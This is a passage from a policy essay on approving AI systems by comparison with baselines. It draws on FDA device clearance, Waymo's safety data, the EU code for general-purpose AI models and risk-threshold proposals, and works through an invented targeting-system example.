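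The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device, and so on back to devices on sale before May 1976, when the current law took effect. Nobody had systematically checked whether those early devices were safe. The Supreme Court said in 1996 that the procedure was "focused on equivalence, not safety". In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, recommended replacing the procedure.

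In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of comparisons behind the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup. The chain went back more than 50 years and included 95 earlier devices, among them metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the ASR XL in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

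The evidence goes beyond one bad hip. In a 2023 study in JAMA, Kadakia and colleagues found that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to undergo one themselves. Even when no earlier device was seriously flawed, small increases in the failure rate can build up. If each device fails 3% more often than its predecessor, a difference most trials would miss, a device 20 generations later fails 81% more often than the first (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81).

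Since 2019 the FDA has let makers of some well-understood devices meet fixed performance criteria instead of testing against a predicate. A fixed criterion stops this drift, because the twentieth device has to pass the same test as the first.

Developers of AI systems often start from a baseline whose safety is as uncertain as that of the pre-1976 devices. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that evaluators often compare AI with human or automated systems that nobody has formally certified. Showing that an AI system is no worse than such a baseline therefore leaves its own safety unknown.

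### Driverless cars and the average driver

Human drivers have no safety certificate either, but we have a lot of data on how often they crash. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, compares its cars with human drivers. It reported that in 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and about 80% fewer with any injury.

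Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. They left out motorways, which the taxis had rarely used, and gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drove most. They also raised the human rate for minor injuries, because the American road safety agency estimates that about a third of injury crashes never reach police records. These corrections are reasonable, but the company that benefits from the comparison chose them. The result for serious injuries is more reliable, because police record most serious crashes and a 90% gap is too large for small errors in the benchmark to explain.

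The benchmark is an average across all drivers, including people who are drunk, speeding or half asleep. That is a fair baseline for estimating what happens if taxis replace ordinary driving, but a sober, careful driver would set a higher standard. Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers who mistreated civilians raised the same issue.

Death rates take much longer to measure than injury rates. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance that they would cover 275 million miles without a death would be about 5% (e^(−1.09 × 2.75)). To show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death, which is more than twice Waymo's 127 million miles.

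A good average also doesn't excuse breaking a particular rule. American drivers must stop for school buses, whatever their overall safety record. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times that school year. Nobody was hurt. Waymo pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries but recalled its software anyway.

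In France, STRMTG requires a reference system of the same type, so a company would normally compare its automated shuttle with another automated shuttle rather than with a human driver.

### The European code for AI models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of these requirements was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

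The code's main test doesn't depend on a comparison. For each major risk, a developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above any the model has reached. The developer must explain how it uses these tiers to keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves later, the tests miss some of its abilities, or people get around its safeguards. The developer may not go ahead until the risk is acceptable.

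This test makes no allowance for a rival that is just as dangerous, unlike the competitor clauses in several companies' policies. Its main weakness is that developers write their own tiers. The code has one exception based on other companies' models. Developers don't have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one anybody can download.

Comparison also plays a part in how much testing a model needs. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

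- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The developer then doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, but it must still find the risk acceptable. It must also know the reference model in detail, including its design and safeguards, so it usually can't use a rival's closed model as the reference.

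The test has some of the weaknesses of American device clearance. A reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The second option resembles the American treatment of pre-1976 devices, although the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks unacceptable. The definition also doesn't clearly exclude a reference model that skipped outside evaluation because it resembled an earlier one. Small increases in risk could then add up to a large one. Developers could prevent this by always comparing new models with one that outsiders had fully tested.

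The code deals better than the FDA with a reference that turns out to be unsafe. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. When the FDA recalls a predicate device, the devices cleared by comparison with it don't automatically lose their clearance.

### Stating added risk in absolute terms

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider how regulators and companies could set limits on risk itself. Where a danger already exists without AI, such as cyberattacks, they would usually limit the increase that AI causes. But they would state that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Blocked arteries in the heart kill about 9 million people a year, so a 5% rise would add about 450,000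 deaths a year. Sharks kill about six people a year, so a 5% rise would add about one death every three years.

An absolute limit can also stop risk from building up as it did in the example of ten releases, which raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 11%. If a regulator let the whole industry add one percentage point and divided it equally among the ten, the total would reach only 2%. MEM divides risk among technical systems in the same way. American rocket regulators did something similar when they gave each of three launch hazards a limit of 30 in a million, but they later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Dividing risk among AI developers would be harder, because nobody knows how many there will be, and those already in the market would want to keep their shares of the permitted risk.

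A limit on the increase in risk still needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues find it unclear whether that baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, whose. They warn that if companies also included competitors' future models in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

They also doubt that anyone can yet estimate these risks well enough to base release decisions on a numerical limit alone. They recommend using such limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which companies can test more reliably. A company that must stay below a limit also has a reason to estimate its risk as low, so regulators may need to check the estimates or make their own.

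Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) go further in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. They accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but call it a "slippery slope" to base the release of downloadable models on such comparisons, because nobody can withdraw those models afterwards. They also recommend setting thresholds well below the point of severe harm. For a downloadable model, the threshold might be halfway to a human expert's ability.

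Their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is itself a comparison. A model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers, technical manuals and internet archives. Because that list contains no other AI models, a competitor's release can't change the threshold. A fixed limit can therefore include a baseline, provided the baseline doesn't rise as more dangerous products appear.

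Other thresholds on their list need more precise wording. One covers any model that people could use to develop offensive autonomous weapons. Read literally, that might include almost any model that writes good software for recognising objects in video.

### A procedure in two stages

These rules and the laws of war suggest a two-stage procedure. The first stage is to check whether a system crosses a limit that applies no matter how well the system compares with the weapon or practice it replaces.

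1. **Prohibition.** Does a treaty or general rule forbid the system, or this use of it?
2. **Control.** Can its users direct it and predict its mistakes well enough in the conditions where they will use it?
3. **Ceiling.** Does a cautious estimate of its risk stay below a ceiling fixed before the tests, preferably by somebody other than the developer?

A system must pass all three of these tests before it is compared with what it would replace, and failing any one rules it out, even if it would be an improvement.

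4. **Alternative.** Compare it with the best feasible alternative that also passes the first stage, including doing nothing.
5. **Date.** Record the baseline and its date. Later systems may face a higher standard but never a lower one.
6. **Total use.** Multiply the harm per use by the expected number of uses, and separate uses that replace something from uses that are new.
7. **Field data.** Check the estimates against results from real use, and suspend approval if conditions change.

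The steps are in this order so that a bad alternative can't excuse a forbidden act. The fourth step is based on the duty to take precautions and on STRMTG's refusal to accept an unsafe reference system. The fifth fixes a date, as Alaga and Chen's pre-AI baseline does, so that small increases can't build up unnoticed. The M85 bomblet's dud rate in Lebanon was about ten times the advertised rate, which is a good argument for the seventh step.

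### A targeting system put to the test

Suppose an army fighting in a city wants to use an AI system that nominates people as targets. Analysts approve or reject each name, and aircraft carry out the strikes. Before any tests, the defence ministry decides that civilians may make up no more than 5% of the people a method approves as targets. To allow for chance, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share must be below 5%. This limit is a test of the method. The law sets no such limit, and meeting it wouldn't make it lawful to strike anyone whose status was in doubt. Each strike must still satisfy the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

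Independent investigators review 200 approved targets for each of four methods. For the two that use the AI system, they first run it alongside the analysts without acting on the names it produces. All the figures are invented.

| Method | Strikes per month | Civilians among 200 approved targets | Upper estimate | Bystanders killed per strike | Civilians killed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
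| Analysts alone, current practice | 50 | 8 (4%) | 7.7% | 0.5 | 27 |
| AI system with a two-minute check | 200 | 6 (3%) | 6.4% | 0.4 | 86 |
| Analysts alone, full check | 30 | 2 (1%) | 3.6% | 0.5 | 15.3 |
| AI system with a full check | 60 | 2 (1%) | 3.6% | 0.4 | 24.6 |

The last column is the number of civilians targeted by mistake plus bystanders killed per strike, multiplied by the number of strikes. Strikes based on the AI system kill fewer bystanders because the system also suggests times when the target is likely to be alone.

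The army's first proposal, the AI system with a two-minute check, fails the first stage because its error rate could plausibly be as high as 6.4%. It fails even though it makes fewer mistakes than current practice and kills fewer civilians per strike, 0.43 instead of 0.54. It would fail even with a lower error rate, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and the last row shows that a full check is feasible. It would also kill more than three times as many civilians a month as current practice does.

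Current practice also exceeds the limit, so the army can't use it as the baseline, and can't continue it just because it came first.

The AI system with a full check passes the first stage, assuming no treaty forbids it and its users understand when it goes wrong. The best alternative that also passes is a full check by analysts alone, which produces 30 strikes a month and 15.3 civilian deaths. Using the AI system for those 30 strikes would kill 12.3 civilians, three fewer. But the army plans 60 strikes, and the other 30 would kill 12.3 civilians who would otherwise have lived. The army can't justify those deaths by pointing to the analysts' record. It has to compare each added strike with capturing the target or leaving them alone.

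If the ministry approves the 30 replacement strikes, it records the date and the new baseline of 12.3 deaths a month. A later version of the system for the same job would have to match that figure, not the analysts' 15.3. Approval would lapse if the army lowered the score needed to nominate someone, widened its definition of a fighter or moved to another city, because the 200 reviewed cases would no longer represent what the system was doing.

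The review is the weakest part of this example. In a real war, investigators often couldn't reach the people who knew whether a dead man had been a fighter. If they left out the doubtful cases, the error rate might look much lower than it was. Under the procedure, missing evidence counts against approval, which gives the army a reason to collect it.

### The charge that any ceiling is arbitrary

Nothing in the example explains why the ceiling should be 5% rather than 4% or 6%. Real ceilings vary far more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that different industries and countries set for accidents killing 1,000 people. The acceptable frequency ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. MEM looks more scientific because it starts from death rates among children, but the fraction it uses, a twentieth, could have been a tenth or a fiftieth.

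The exact figure for a fixed limit is partly arbitrary, as it is for speed limits, but that isn't a good reason to have none. Regulators also agree more closely about the risk to an individual. Koessler and colleagues find that many use the same limit of one death per million people a year. A comparison doesn't avoid arbitrariness either, because somebody has to choose the comparator. In the ammunition store example, that choice changed the result from nine fewer deaths to three more.

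Setting the limit before the results are known matters more than finding the perfect number. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model, or an army in the middle of an offensive, has strong reasons to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes that harder. Regulators are better placed than developers to set the limit, because the public bears much of the risk.

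The objection is more serious for rare catastrophes. If estimates of the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic differ by a factor of 100, a precise ceiling on that chance gives a false impression of accuracy. A limit on what the model can do, with a wide safety margin, is then more useful.

### When a ceiling blocks a safer replacement

A fixed limit can do serious harm if people apply it without thinking. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly 12 per 100,000 inhabitants, which is 12 times what MEM allows. Suppose driverless cars replaced all human driving and cut deaths by 80%. They would still kill 8,000 people a year, or 2.4 per 100,000, and would fail the MEM test. Banning them for that reason would lead to 32,000 more deaths a year than allowing them.

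Fixed limits, which apply however well AI compares with what it replaces, should cover forbidden acts, such as attacking civilians, and irreversible catastrophes. Ordinary accidents need a more flexible rule. British nuclear regulators use two thresholds for each plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. A road regulator could put driverless cars in a similar middle band and license them on condition that deaths keep falling.

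The licence should also depend on whether the new system replaces the old one. If driverless taxis mostly attracted people who would otherwise have taken the train, many of the 32,000 lives would not be saved. STRMTG avoids this uncertainty by giving no credit for passengers who switch from more dangerous transport. That protects standards on the railways, but it would be too strict for a technology whose main benefit comes from replacing human drivers.

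Part of the answer for weapons is to apply the same limit to old and new systems. In the targeting example, rejecting the two-minute check doesn't mean the army can keep its current practice, because that fails the limit too. A limit that covered only AI would leave the worse human method in place.

Using a baseline with a fixed limit still leaves some hard cases, such as Wood's command centre, where a ban on the drone could leave a commander with the deadlier bomb. If the same conditions keep recurring and field data show that an exception would save lives without encouraging misuse, the states that made the rule should change it for everyone. A commander should not make the exception alone in the middle of a battle.
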